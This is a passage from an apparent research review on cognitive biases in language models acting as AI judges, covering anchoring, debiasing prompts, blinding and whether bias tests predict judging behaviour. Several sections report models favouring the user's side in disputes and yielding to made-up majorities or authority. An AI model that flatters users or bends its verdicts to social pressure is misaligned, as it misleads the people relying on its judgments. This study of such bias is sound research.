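A claim about a model's internal mechanism needs the last kind of evidence and two controls. A matched prompt without the anchor separates the anchor's effect from that of the rest of the prompt. A random change of similar size tests whether general disruption could explain the result. Owusu and colleagues used both controls. The causal tracing on SynAnchors used neither, and the steering in *CogBias* did no better than its random control.

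### Is the mechanism human-like?

None of these results favors either psychological explanation over simple copying. Insufficient adjustment predicts an internal estimate that starts near the anchor and then moves away from it, but no study has found one. On the original United Nations question, where the true share is about 28%, adjusting from an anchor of 10 towards the truth should have given an answer above 10%, but Llama 2 7B's average answer was 0.1%.

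SynAnchors gives some support to selective accessibility. Eight of the 11 models tested were anchored on a larger share of comparison questions than of unrelated-number questions. But the two sets used different questions and scoring rules, and a number in a comparison question may also seem more informative. None of the studies measured which facts became active.

GPT-4.1's threshold-like response to earlier scores fits neither explanation well, because it hardly depended on the score's value.

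An experiment could separate copying from selective accessibility by transferring only the activations at the subject of the question from an anchored run to an unanchored one. If the anchor changed which facts are active, the estimate should move even though the new prompt doesn't contain the number. The researchers would have to check that the transferred activations didn't contain a copy of the number, which could be difficult.

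## Human debiasing techniques tried on models

A technique can reduce a bias even if nobody knows its cause. Psychologists still disagree about why people anchor, but they have spent decades testing debiasing techniques, which are meant to weaken anchoring and other biases. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews this work. Some techniques try to make people more skilled or more motivated, some give them a better procedure, and others change what they see. Many of these have a simple equivalent in a prompt. They are meant to prevent an AI judge's errors, whereas the minority veto and the regression method correct errors afterwards.

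A lower bias score isn't enough to show that a technique works. The model may also have become less accurate, or it may now be biased in the opposite direction.

### Warnings

The simplest technique is to tell people about a bias and hope that they correct for it. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) gave language models two instructions that other researchers had used on crowd workers. One names a bias and asks the judge to be aware of it, and the other asks the judge to answer as most people would. They also tried asking the models for a reason.

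In a real judging task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers on the CoBBLEr benchmark, which measures six biases. The table shows two of them. The majority score is the share of pairs in which the judge followed a claim that 80% of people preferred one answer, and did so again when the experimenters switched the claim to the other answer. A judge choosing at random would score 0.25. The length score is the share of choices that went to the longer answer, minus 0.5.

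| Prompt | Majority, GPT-3.5 | Majority, GPT-4 | Length, GPT-3.5 | Length, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.524 | 0.214 | 0.096 | 0.031 |
| Give a reason | 0.368 | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.038 |
| Answer as most people would | 0.955 | 0.255 | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| Warning that names the bias | 0.260 | 0.142 | 0.119 | −0.011 |

The warning halved GPT-3.5's tendency to follow the majority and reduced GPT-4's by a third, but it slightly increased GPT-3.5's preference for long answers. It didn't reduce the effect of answer order either. GPT-4 picked by position in 15.2% of pairs without the warning and 15.3% with it. For the other three biases, the warning helped GPT-3.5 slightly and GPT-4 hardly at all. Asking for the answer most people would give made GPT-3.5 much more biased, which is unsurprising when the prompt also states what most people prefer.

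Sumita and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so we don't know whether the warned judges made better choices. A low majority score could also mean that a judge avoids the majority's choice, as in Koo and colleagues' results for GPT-4. Developers can only use this kind of warning against a bias they already suspect.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, did measure accuracy, on questions about finance, medicine and law with two possible answers. Each prompt contained one of three cues, or all three together, and the cues always favored the wrong answer:

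- Most people think this answer is correct.
- This answer is correct for 70% of the questions.
- Choosing the other answer will lead to severe punishment if it is wrong, while choosing this one never will.

A warning about bias raised average accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points in the four models tested. It worked best against the claim about most people. For example, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical questions from 63% to 90% with that cue, but only from 4% to 14% with the threat of punishment. When all three cues were present, GPT-4o got every medical question wrong, with or without the warning.

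Giving in to the threat may not be a mistake. Someone who wants to avoid punishment should choose the answer that never leads to it, unless being right matters more to them. The experiment counts this choice as an error because the model's task is to report the correct answer whatever the consequences.

Instructions to ignore something can also overcorrect. Jhang gave models short descriptions of situations and asked how likely a certain outcome was. In another condition, the prompt revealed that the outcome had happened, then instructed the model to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. People in this position usually overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which is called hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead gave slightly lower probabilities than when they didn't know the outcome. For Gemini, the drop was about 2 points with low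 reasoning effort and 4 points with high effort. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points, so the instruction probably contributed to the drop in that model. The experiment used everyday situations and didn't test models judging another model's work.

When AI judges had seen earlier scores or labels, a warning restored some of their accuracy on marketing messages but left the penalty they gave a summary about as large as before. Lou and Sun also found that telling GPT models to ignore an anchor didn't reliably work.

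### Considering the opposite

People tend to look for reasons why their first answer is right. Asking them to think of reasons why it might be wrong is one of the more successful debiasing techniques. According to Axt and To, it has reduced hindsight bias, overconfidence, anchoring and biased evaluation of scientific studies. It may work by making people less certain, or by leading them to settle on an answer between their first one and the alternative. If so, the technique should help when the first answer is too extreme and hurt when that answer is right.

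Considering the opposite doesn't always have a large effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a company's supplier after seeing a high anchor, much like an AI judge that sees an earlier score. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating of the supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75, but didn't significantly change their rating of its service. It also lowered the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%.

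*Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested a version of this technique on 11 models with a classic rule-discovery task. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes three more, finds out whether they fit and guesses the rule. For example, the numbers might be 2, 4, 6 and the rule "increasing numbers". A model that suspects "even numbers going up by two" will learn little from testing 8, 10, 12, because those numbers fit both rules. Testing 1, 2, 3 would show that its guess is wrong. The models often proposed numbers that fit their guess, as people do. Instructions developed for people, such as to consider counterexamples, raised the average rate of finding the rule from 42% to 56%.

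This improves accuracy, but in this task the model can test whether its doubts are right. An AI judge that only reads a text can't do that, although a judge with tools could, for example by running code on an input that might break it.

*DeFrame* applies the same idea to framing. It starts from the observation that a model may reject the statement that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. (The two aren't quite equivalent, but they express much the same stereotype.) The procedure has four steps, each with its own call to the model:

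1. Answer the question.
2. Reword the question in the opposite frame.
3. Write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and consistently.
4. Revise the original answer using the guideline.

The main measure, framing disparity, is the difference between a model's bias under positive and negative wording. On a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, the procedure reduced the disparity by 92% and the overall bias by 93%, averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Existing debiasing prompts often reduced the overall bias but left much of the disparity.

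Most of the improvement may come from the revision itself. Asking Llama 3.1 8B only for a revision cut the disparity on questions about disability from 12.3 to 2.1 points, and the full procedure cut it to 0.2. On questions about gender and race, adding the opposite wording to the other steps changed the size of the disparity by less than 0.3 points.

The benchmark questions also can't reveal overcorrection. They leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown", and a model that always chose it would get a perfect score despite being useless on questions that do have an answer. Nobody tested the procedure on an AI judge, where it would mean asking whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect before giving a verdict. That would take four calls per verdict, and small judges often contradict themselves on such pairs of questions.

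### Slower reasoning

If biases come from quick, intuitive judgments, people should show less bias when they take more time and effort. The evidence for this is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally tired people adjusted less from an anchor, but its own experiment found no increase in anchoring when people had just woken up in the middle of the night. Axt and To describe the evidence for financial incentives as weak. Having to justify a decision to others seems to help more. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* reports Richard Larrick's explanation that trying harder only helps people who already know the right strategy.

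The equivalent for a model is to write out its reasoning before answering. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias, using seven models and 30 management decisions from Malberg and colleagues' set. The decisions covered six biases, including anchoring and framing, with five decisions for each. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, or with the same model with its reasoning turned off.

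The reasoning models had slightly larger biases on average, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074). Bias also didn't reliably fall as the models reasoned for longer. However, when allowed up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of only 620 and GPT-5.1 only 118, so much longer reasoning might still reduce bias.

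A simpler instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, looked more promising. It reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but this isn't strong evidence, since all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

Reasoning has helped much more on problems whose answers the model can work out. It removed nearly all of the belief bias in Qwen3's judgments of syllogisms. Jhang also tested four models on probability problems with exact answers, and asking them to work through the arithmetic reduced their average error from 5.05 percentage points to 0.76. This fits Larrick's point, since there is a known method for checking a syllogism or combining probabilities but no standard method for deciding how much of a budget to spend on social media.

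Reasoning can even make a cue more effective. When Lyu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to think step by step about medical questions under threat of punishment, its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 3.0%, probably because the model worked out which answer would never lead to punishment. Results for AI judges vary. Asking for a reason made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 follow a made-up majority less often, but step-by-step grading increased the effect of an earlier score on GPT-4.1.

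### Several estimates from one mind

Averaging guesses from many people usually gives a better estimate than a typical single guess, because some guesses are too high and others too low. Averaging several guesses from one person also helps to some extent. In a study described by Axt and To, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed again as someone who would disagree with them. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy, and did so more than when people imagined someone who agreed with them.

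How much averaging helps depends on how independent the errors are. If each of *n* estimates has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

With five estimates and a *σ* of 10, the standard deviation of the average's error is 4.5 if the errors are independent, but 9.2 if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects all the estimates equally, so an anchor that raises each estimate by 6 points also raises the average by 6 points.

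Five estimates in one reply are far from independent. A model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the first estimate can act as an anchor for the second. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. When asked for a single estimate in another call, it gave 2%. The five numbers look more like a range around one guess than five attempts at the problem.

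Making five separate calls would prevent the estimates from influencing each other. But every call would use the same prompt and model, so averaging would reduce only the random variation between replies, not the effect of an anchor in the prompt.

In a preregistered study, Jhang compared single estimates with weighted averages of five. Of 45 tests across five model configurations, 11 confirmed an effect. Some of these were about other questions, such as whether models estimate related probabilities more consistently when they see them together. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum that Jhang had defined as interesting, and it was harmful. Jhang told GPT-OSS 120B that an outcome had happened and then asked for the probability that it had, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased the model's error by 10.7 percentage points, but reduced Sonnet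 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

The effects on anchoring were also mixed. With anchors from a random number generator, asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3 8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS 120B's from 0.04 to 0.20. These comparisons weren't among the confirmed tests. They suggest that the technique might help a model that otherwise copies the anchor, but can increase anchoring in one that is mostly unaffected by it.

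A follow-up experiment separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. It tested Qwen3 8B again, along with three models that weren't in the first experiment, including Gemma 4 26B. Some problems required Bayes' rule. Others gave the success rates of two groups, or the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall success rate. For example, if 60% of people are in a group with a 50% success rate and the rest are in a group with a 40% success rate, the answer is 46%. The table shows the average errors in percentage points. The framing gap is the difference between a model's answers to the success and failure versions.

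| Prompt | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, two groups | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic step by step | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights increased the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang calculated a plain average of the same replies instead of a weighted one, the results changed by less than 0.1 points. So the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, perhaps because it gave the models more to do.

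Several estimates were better than one on problems with two groups but worse on problems that needed Bayes' rule. Much of the improvement on the two-group problems came from Gemma, at least with weights. Working through the arithmetic was best on all three measures. None of these experiments involved judging, and grades usually have no exact answer to calculate.

### Natural frequencies

People often find probabilities easier to combine when they see them as counts. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Many people think that someone with a positive result almost certainly has the disease. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people do better with natural frequencies, such as these:

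- Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive.
- Of the 9,900 without it, 990 test positive.

So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive have the disease, or about 8.3%. The counts reduce the arithmetic and make the base rate hard to overlook. Axt and To report that people who trained with frequencies also retained the skill longer and applied it better to new problems.

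Jhang gave models problems with these numbers in both formats. The models were already nearly perfect with ordinary probabilities, so frequencies could hardly improve their answers. This is a ceiling effect, the opposite of the floor effect that makes base models look unbiased. The result doesn't show that frequencies wouldn't help a model that neglects base rates.

Another change of format reduced copying but made answers less accurate, so tests need to measure both. Jhang asked four models to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, which makes it harder to copy a percentage from the problem. The share of replies that repeated one of the problem's numbers fell from 31% to 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points.

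Developers can use natural frequencies with a judge only when its task involves rates. For example, they could tell the judge that 60 of the last 1,000 answers were wrong instead of giving an error rate of 6%. Jhang's experiments didn't include such a task.

### Withholding the information

The most direct way to prevent a bias is to keep the person from learning the biasing fact, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen. Preventing the bias is much harder once someone knows the fact. Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that people can't reliably work out what they would have thought without it, even when they are told to try or paid for succeeding. They may still be able to limit its effect on their decisions. In a mock jury study that Axt and To describe, inadmissible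 evidence made people think worse of the defendant but didn't change their verdicts.

Christian and Mazor tested whether models can ignore what they know. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B made yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in 65 scenarios. Each scenario came in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the models' answers were from their blinded answers, in log-odds of "yes".

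| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, and with the redacted copy no significant preference remained. But the instructions also changed how often the models said "yes" regardless of group. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 went from favoring men to favoring women when told to answer as if it didn't know.

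Log-odds can exaggerate how much this matters. A change from 5 to 9 raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to 99.99%, which would almost never change a decision. An equally large change from −2 to 2 raises it from 12% to 88%. The table shows that the models couldn't reproduce their blinded answers, but not how many decisions changed.

In a second experiment, which was closer to judging, the models read both sides of 60 disputes and chose one, with the user's side labeled "my side". Both models strongly favored the user, by an average of 16.1 in log-odds for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and showed a bias of 5.9 against the user.

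Leaving a fact out of a new call removes its influence on a model completely, whereas a person who has learned the fact can't erase it from memory. Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights, and its information about a particular case comes from the text in the current call. The new call therefore runs the same computation as if nobody had ever mentioned the fact. Deleting the fact from a copy later in the same conversation doesn't achieve this, because the original is still part of the model's input.

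Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for calling themselves with the biasing information removed. When the models had to ignore race and gender, they used the tool in at most 35% of cases and often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. The researchers then supplied answers from calls that had been properly blinded. Both models usually adopted these answers, which brought them closer to their blinded decisions than any instruction had and left no significant preference for any group. In the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Developers can avoid this remaining bias by using the blinded verdict directly instead of passing it to a model that has been told who the user is.

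Lyu and colleagues automated the removal of biasing content from prompts. A model checks each sentence of a prompt for it, identifies the type of bias and rewrites the prompt, repeating these steps until it finds nothing more. The model then answers the rewritten prompt. The table shows accuracy with the misleading cues, averaged over the three subject areas and the four cue conditions.

| Model | No remedy | Warning | Step by step | One rewrite | Repeated rewrites |
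|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 51.7% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 59.9% | 57.9% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 61.4% | 57.8% | 82.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 60.2% | 57.1% | 67.0% | 82.6% |

Rewriting the prompt helped far more than warnings or step-by-step reasoning, probably because a successful rewrite removes the biasing cue, so the model doesn't have to ignore it. GPT-4o rewrote prompts almost as well in one attempt as in several, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Llama model needed several attempts.

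All the cues in this experiment were misleading, so removing them could only help. If 70% of the answers really had been "yes", deleting the sentence that said so would have removed useful evidence. An AI judge would also lose useful evidence if an earlier verdict from a reliable source were deleted. Lyu and colleagues leave AI judges for future work, so it is unknown how often their method would delete something a judge needs, such as part of the answer it is grading.

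A fresh call also can't remove what a model learned in training, such as the fact that whales don't live on land, which can still sway a judge with a belief bias. The developer can only hide that the argument is about whales, for instance by replacing the word with a made-up one. Jhang cites an experiment by Chadimová and colleagues in which replacing the suggestive words in the Linda problem with meaningless strings led to fewer errors. Replacing words in this way would only suit a judge that grades validity.

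## Whether bias test scores predict how a model judges

Most of the debiasing trials used short written problems instead of judging tasks. Their results are useful to someone running an AI judge only if a model that is biased on such problems is also biased as a judge.

A psychology test of bias has predictive validity for judging if models that score higher on the test also tend to shift their verdicts more when the same cue appears in a judging task. Positive averages on both tasks don't establish this. Suppose three models have test scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and verdict shifts of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both averages are 0.4, but the models with higher test scores have smaller verdict shifts.

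No published study appears to have tested directly, across many models, whether bias test scores predict how a model judges. The closest study, *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), compared two kinds of social pressure in 15 models. Models that more often gave in to one authoritative user also tended to give in to three agents that agreed on a wrong answer. The correlation was about 0.56, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.83. Neither task involved judging, and the comparison did not control for the models' general ability.

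A prediction also has to be about one bias at a time. In Kraishan's experiment, all seven models anchored in the same direction as people (average score 0.163) but showed framing effects in the opposite direction (average −0.336).

### Questionnaires that failed to predict behavior

Researchers have tested this kind of prediction more thoroughly for attitudes than for cognitive biases. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with behavior:

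- For sexism, each model wrote 24 reference letters for a woman and 24 for a man. The measure was how much the letters differed in their use of stereotyped words.
- For racism, it recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users who were moving to a new city. The measure was the gap in how prosperous the neighborhoods were.
- For morality, it gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported a particular moral value.

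One model couldn't follow the instructions for these tasks, which left 16. On sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its letters had the highest sexism score. On moral values, the correlations were weakly positive or negative.

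Some of the questionnaire scores hardly measured bias, because the models' answers depended on the order of the options. When Jung and colleagues reversed that order, Qwen2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on sexism, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on racism. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on racism, which is what would happen if it always picked the first option. *GYROval* (2026) describes a larger analysis by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Response bias, which includes habits such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's answers.

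The behavior measures have problems too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that such studies often use behavioral tasks that nobody has validated separately. For instance, the list of stereotypically female words for the reference letters included "him" and "her" but not "his". An ordinary letter about a woman would therefore contain more of these words than the same letter about a man.

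Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger guardrails that a request for a reference letter does not. A test of anchoring or conformity may avoid this problem because it compares a model's answers to two versions of a task instead of asking for its opinions. The failure of these questionnaires is therefore a reason to doubt bias tests, but it doesn't prove that those tests fail too.

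### Accuracy and position flips in eight judges

AI judges that changed their verdicts more often when two answers swapped places also tended to be less accurate in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026). Yang, Hou and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult pairs of answers. Qwen3 1.7B made these position flips on 32% of the pairs, and the MiniMax models on 12% to 15%. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was very strong, at −0.957.

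Part of this correlation is built in. When a verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If *f* is the flip rate and *a* is the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs, its average accuracy over both orders is

(1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* / 2

With *a* at 0.90, a flip rate of 32% gives an accuracy of 77%, and a flip rate of 13% gives 85%. More flips would therefore lower accuracy even if the judges were equally accurate on the pairs they didn't flip. The eight judges come from only two families, and the MiniMax models were very similar, so the correlation is based on fewer than eight independent cases. Yang and colleagues describe it as an association and don't claim a mechanism.

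Both measures also come from the same judging task. The result suggests that accurate judges tend to have less position bias, but it can't show whether a psychology test would have identified them.

### How general ability can create a correlation

If more capable models are less biased in every task, then any two bias measures will correlate, even if the biases have nothing else in common. In the simplest case, where ability (*A*) is the only link between them,

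correlation of *T* and *J* = (correlation of *T* and *A*) × (correlation of *J* and *A*)

Some evidence supports both links. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible on classic bias tests, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that more powerful judges tended to be more robust. Jhang also cites a study in which reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations. But the pattern isn't universal. The stronger GPT models in Lou and Sun's tests still anchored, and among judges that saw an earlier score, the effect was uneven across Llama sizes and types of task.

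The results in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* can be used to check the formula on two judging biases. For each bias, the study gives the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong when a cue for that bias was added. Across the 11 judges that write out their verdicts, the shares for answers that flatter or agree with the user and for made-up majorities have a correlation of 0.68. The judges' overall accuracy on unaltered items can account for this correlation, so it doesn't show a common weakness for social pressure. The two shares have correlations of −0.85 and −0.81 with accuracy, and the product of these is 0.69. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between the two biases is about −0.03.

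Random answers may explain some of this. A judge that picks between two answers at random gets half of its verdicts right, and if it picks at random again after a cue is added, it gets half of those wrong. It would seem very biased on both tests without responding to either cue. JudgeLM 7B, which was right only 53% of the time, switched about 40% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones on both tests. But 11 judges are too few to rule out a real link. With accuracy held constant, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.65 to 0.61.

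Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem with BBQ, a popular test of social stereotypes. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct reply is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may say "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Across 53 models, accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

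Ability can also raise a model's bias on one measure while lowering it on another. In Jung and colleagues' housing task, the gap between white and Black users was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen2.5 72B. Perhaps the smallest models know too little about American neighborhoods to treat the two groups differently. If larger models are also better at recognizing a racist statement on a questionnaire, ability alone could produce a negative correlation between the two measures.

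### Close and clear comparisons

How much a judge's verdicts shift also depends on what it is judging. Ye and colleagues used two main sets of answer pairs. The first had factual questions, each with a clearly better and a worse answer written by GPT-4 Turbo. The second, the preference data, had preferred and rejected answers from datasets used to train models. Bias was stronger on the preference data. For example, the six judges kept 88% to 98% of their factual verdicts when the worse answer was made longer, but only 61% to 79% of their preference verdicts when the prompt mentioned a made-up majority. Ye and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs were closer in quality, so a small bias was enough to change the verdict.

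This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because each set had its own cues. When Ye and colleagues tested emotional wording on the factual set, only 65% to 80% of verdicts stayed the same. Asking again without any cue also changed about 8% to 14% of the preference verdicts, compared with at most 3% of the factual ones.

Lukassen and colleagues have better evidence because they compared verdicts within the same tests. They found that most cues mainly flipped the typed decision models' close calls. They also measured how far each cue moved the models' probabilities. The choice of test explained 25% of the variance in these shifts, and the choice of model only 1.4%. The models therefore differed little in overall bias, which leaves little for a general bias test to predict. They differed more on single cues. For example, swapping the answers flipped at most 8 in 100 verdicts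 beyond chance for Jev, but 24 for Tev1.

Closeness can even reverse the ranking of two judges. Take an invented example in which a cue favors the worse answer in each pair:

| Judge | Strength of the cue (log-odds) | Picks worse answer, no cue | Picks worse answer, cue | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| B | 0.6 | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

Judge A finds most of the pairs easy, so a test that measured the strength of the cue perfectly would predict the wrong order.

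### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would give the same models matched pairs of tasks. In one task, a manager chooses between two suppliers and reads that 90% of colleagues prefer the second. In the other, a judge chooses between two answers and reads that 90% of people prefer the second. Both tasks would have the same number of options and the same reply format. The experimenters would pick items so that, without the 90% statement, each model finds the choice about equally close in both tasks. The statement would favor good and bad options equally often.

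Matching the format could make the scores agree even if the two tasks measure different biases. In Desai and colleagues' analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept. The study therefore needs a second cue besides the majority, such as an irrelevant number, in both kinds of task. If the claim is right, the supplier test should predict the majority's effect on the judge much better than the number's effect. If it predicts both equally well, ability or format is the more likely explanation.

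Experimenters should measure ability on separate questions without cues and control for it in the analysis. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar correction that removes the one dimension of general ability that may drive scores on many benchmarks. Experimenters should also count changed verdicts instead of asking an AI judge to rate how biased a model seems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior agreed with the model's self-description in a way that human ratings did not.

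Repeated runs matter because noise weakens correlations. If the two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂ (the share of the variance between models that isn't noise), then

expected correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Jung and colleagues ran each model with five random seeds. The spread of the models' sexism scores for the letters implies a reliability of about 0.49 for one run and 0.83 for the average of five. If both measures were this noisy and the true correlation was 0.7, the expected observed correlation would be 0.34 with one run and 0.58 with five. A study would need about 65 models with one run each to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, but only about 21 models with five runs each. Repeated runs don't capture differences between training seeds, which can also change a model's bias scores.

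The number of models is the hardest requirement. A correlation *r* across *n* models reaches the usual 5% significance threshold only if it is larger than

*t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

where *t* is the critical value from the *t* distribution. With eight models, *t* is 2.447 and the threshold is about 0.71. The table shows the threshold for larger samples, and roughly how often a study would reach it if the true correlation was 0.5.

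| Models | Correlation needed | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 23% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 81% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 99% |

A study of eight models would therefore usually miss a real link of this size. Any significant correlation it did find would exaggerate the link, because with eight models only correlations above 0.71 count as significant. The 16 models in Jung and colleagues' comparison are also a small sample. A measured correlation of 0 across 16 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

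These figures assume that the models are independent. If models from the same family behaved identically, 32 models from eight families would amount to only eight cases, and the threshold would be 0.71 again. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families when calculating their intervals. The study would therefore need about 30 families to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and more if the measures were noisy.

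A developer who only wants to know whether a particular judge follows majorities can test it on a sample of its real work without waiting for such a study. Lukassen and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole set of tests on a new model costs a few dollars.

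## What a human-like result shows about a model

A developer who tests a judge on its own work learns how much a cue moves that judge's verdicts. Researchers often want to conclude more than that, because the cue comes from a psychology experiment and psychologists already have explanations and remedies for its effect on people. The argument usually goes like this:

1. People show bias B because of some process P.
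2. When a model gets the same cue, its answers shift as people's do.
3. So the model has bias B.
4. It has B because of process P.
5. It will show B in other tasks too.
6. Remedies that reduce B in people will reduce it in the model.

Statements 1 and 2 are the evidence, and each of the other four is a separate inference. A controlled experiment can establish that the model has "bias B" if the term only means a systematic shift caused by something irrelevant. The norm must also fit the task, and the shift must recur with other wordings and items. To show that P is the cause, researchers need an experiment in which P and the competing explanations predict different results. To support a claim about other tasks, they need measurements from those tasks. To support a claim about a remedy, they need to test the remedy and measure accuracy too.

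Psychologists disagree about why people anchor, so saying that a model anchors for the same reason as people doesn't yet explain why the model anchors.

### The case for machine psychology

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean studying models with behavioral experiments like those in psychology. They argue that behavior is what users encounter, and that it is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about a model's internals. They add that behavioral experiments also work on very large models and on commercial ones whose internals are secret.

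Human findings also help researchers decide what to test. Researchers could add endless irrelevant details to a prompt, and psychology has identified many that sway people. The same details may sway models, since people wrote most of the text that models learn from. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, call human studies a "search heuristic" for model failures. They add that researchers have paid less attention to biases that only models have, which such a search could easily miss.

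Hagendorff and colleagues want experiments to start from a hypothesis about what the model should do if it has a certain trait and what it should do if it doesn't. A good control rules out other explanations for the first result. The second result doesn't prove that the model lacks the trait, since people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong.

They also defend using psychological terms for models. A term like "deference" can help explain what a model does even if no particular part of the network corresponds to it, and the same is true of the terms we use for people. This seems right as long as the term leads to new predictions, because just renaming the shift that the experiment measured would not explain it.

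### Models that know the experiment

A model may produce a human-like result because it has read about the experiment. Hagendorff and colleagues raise this objection, and say that many studies copy tasks from psychology papers without changing them.

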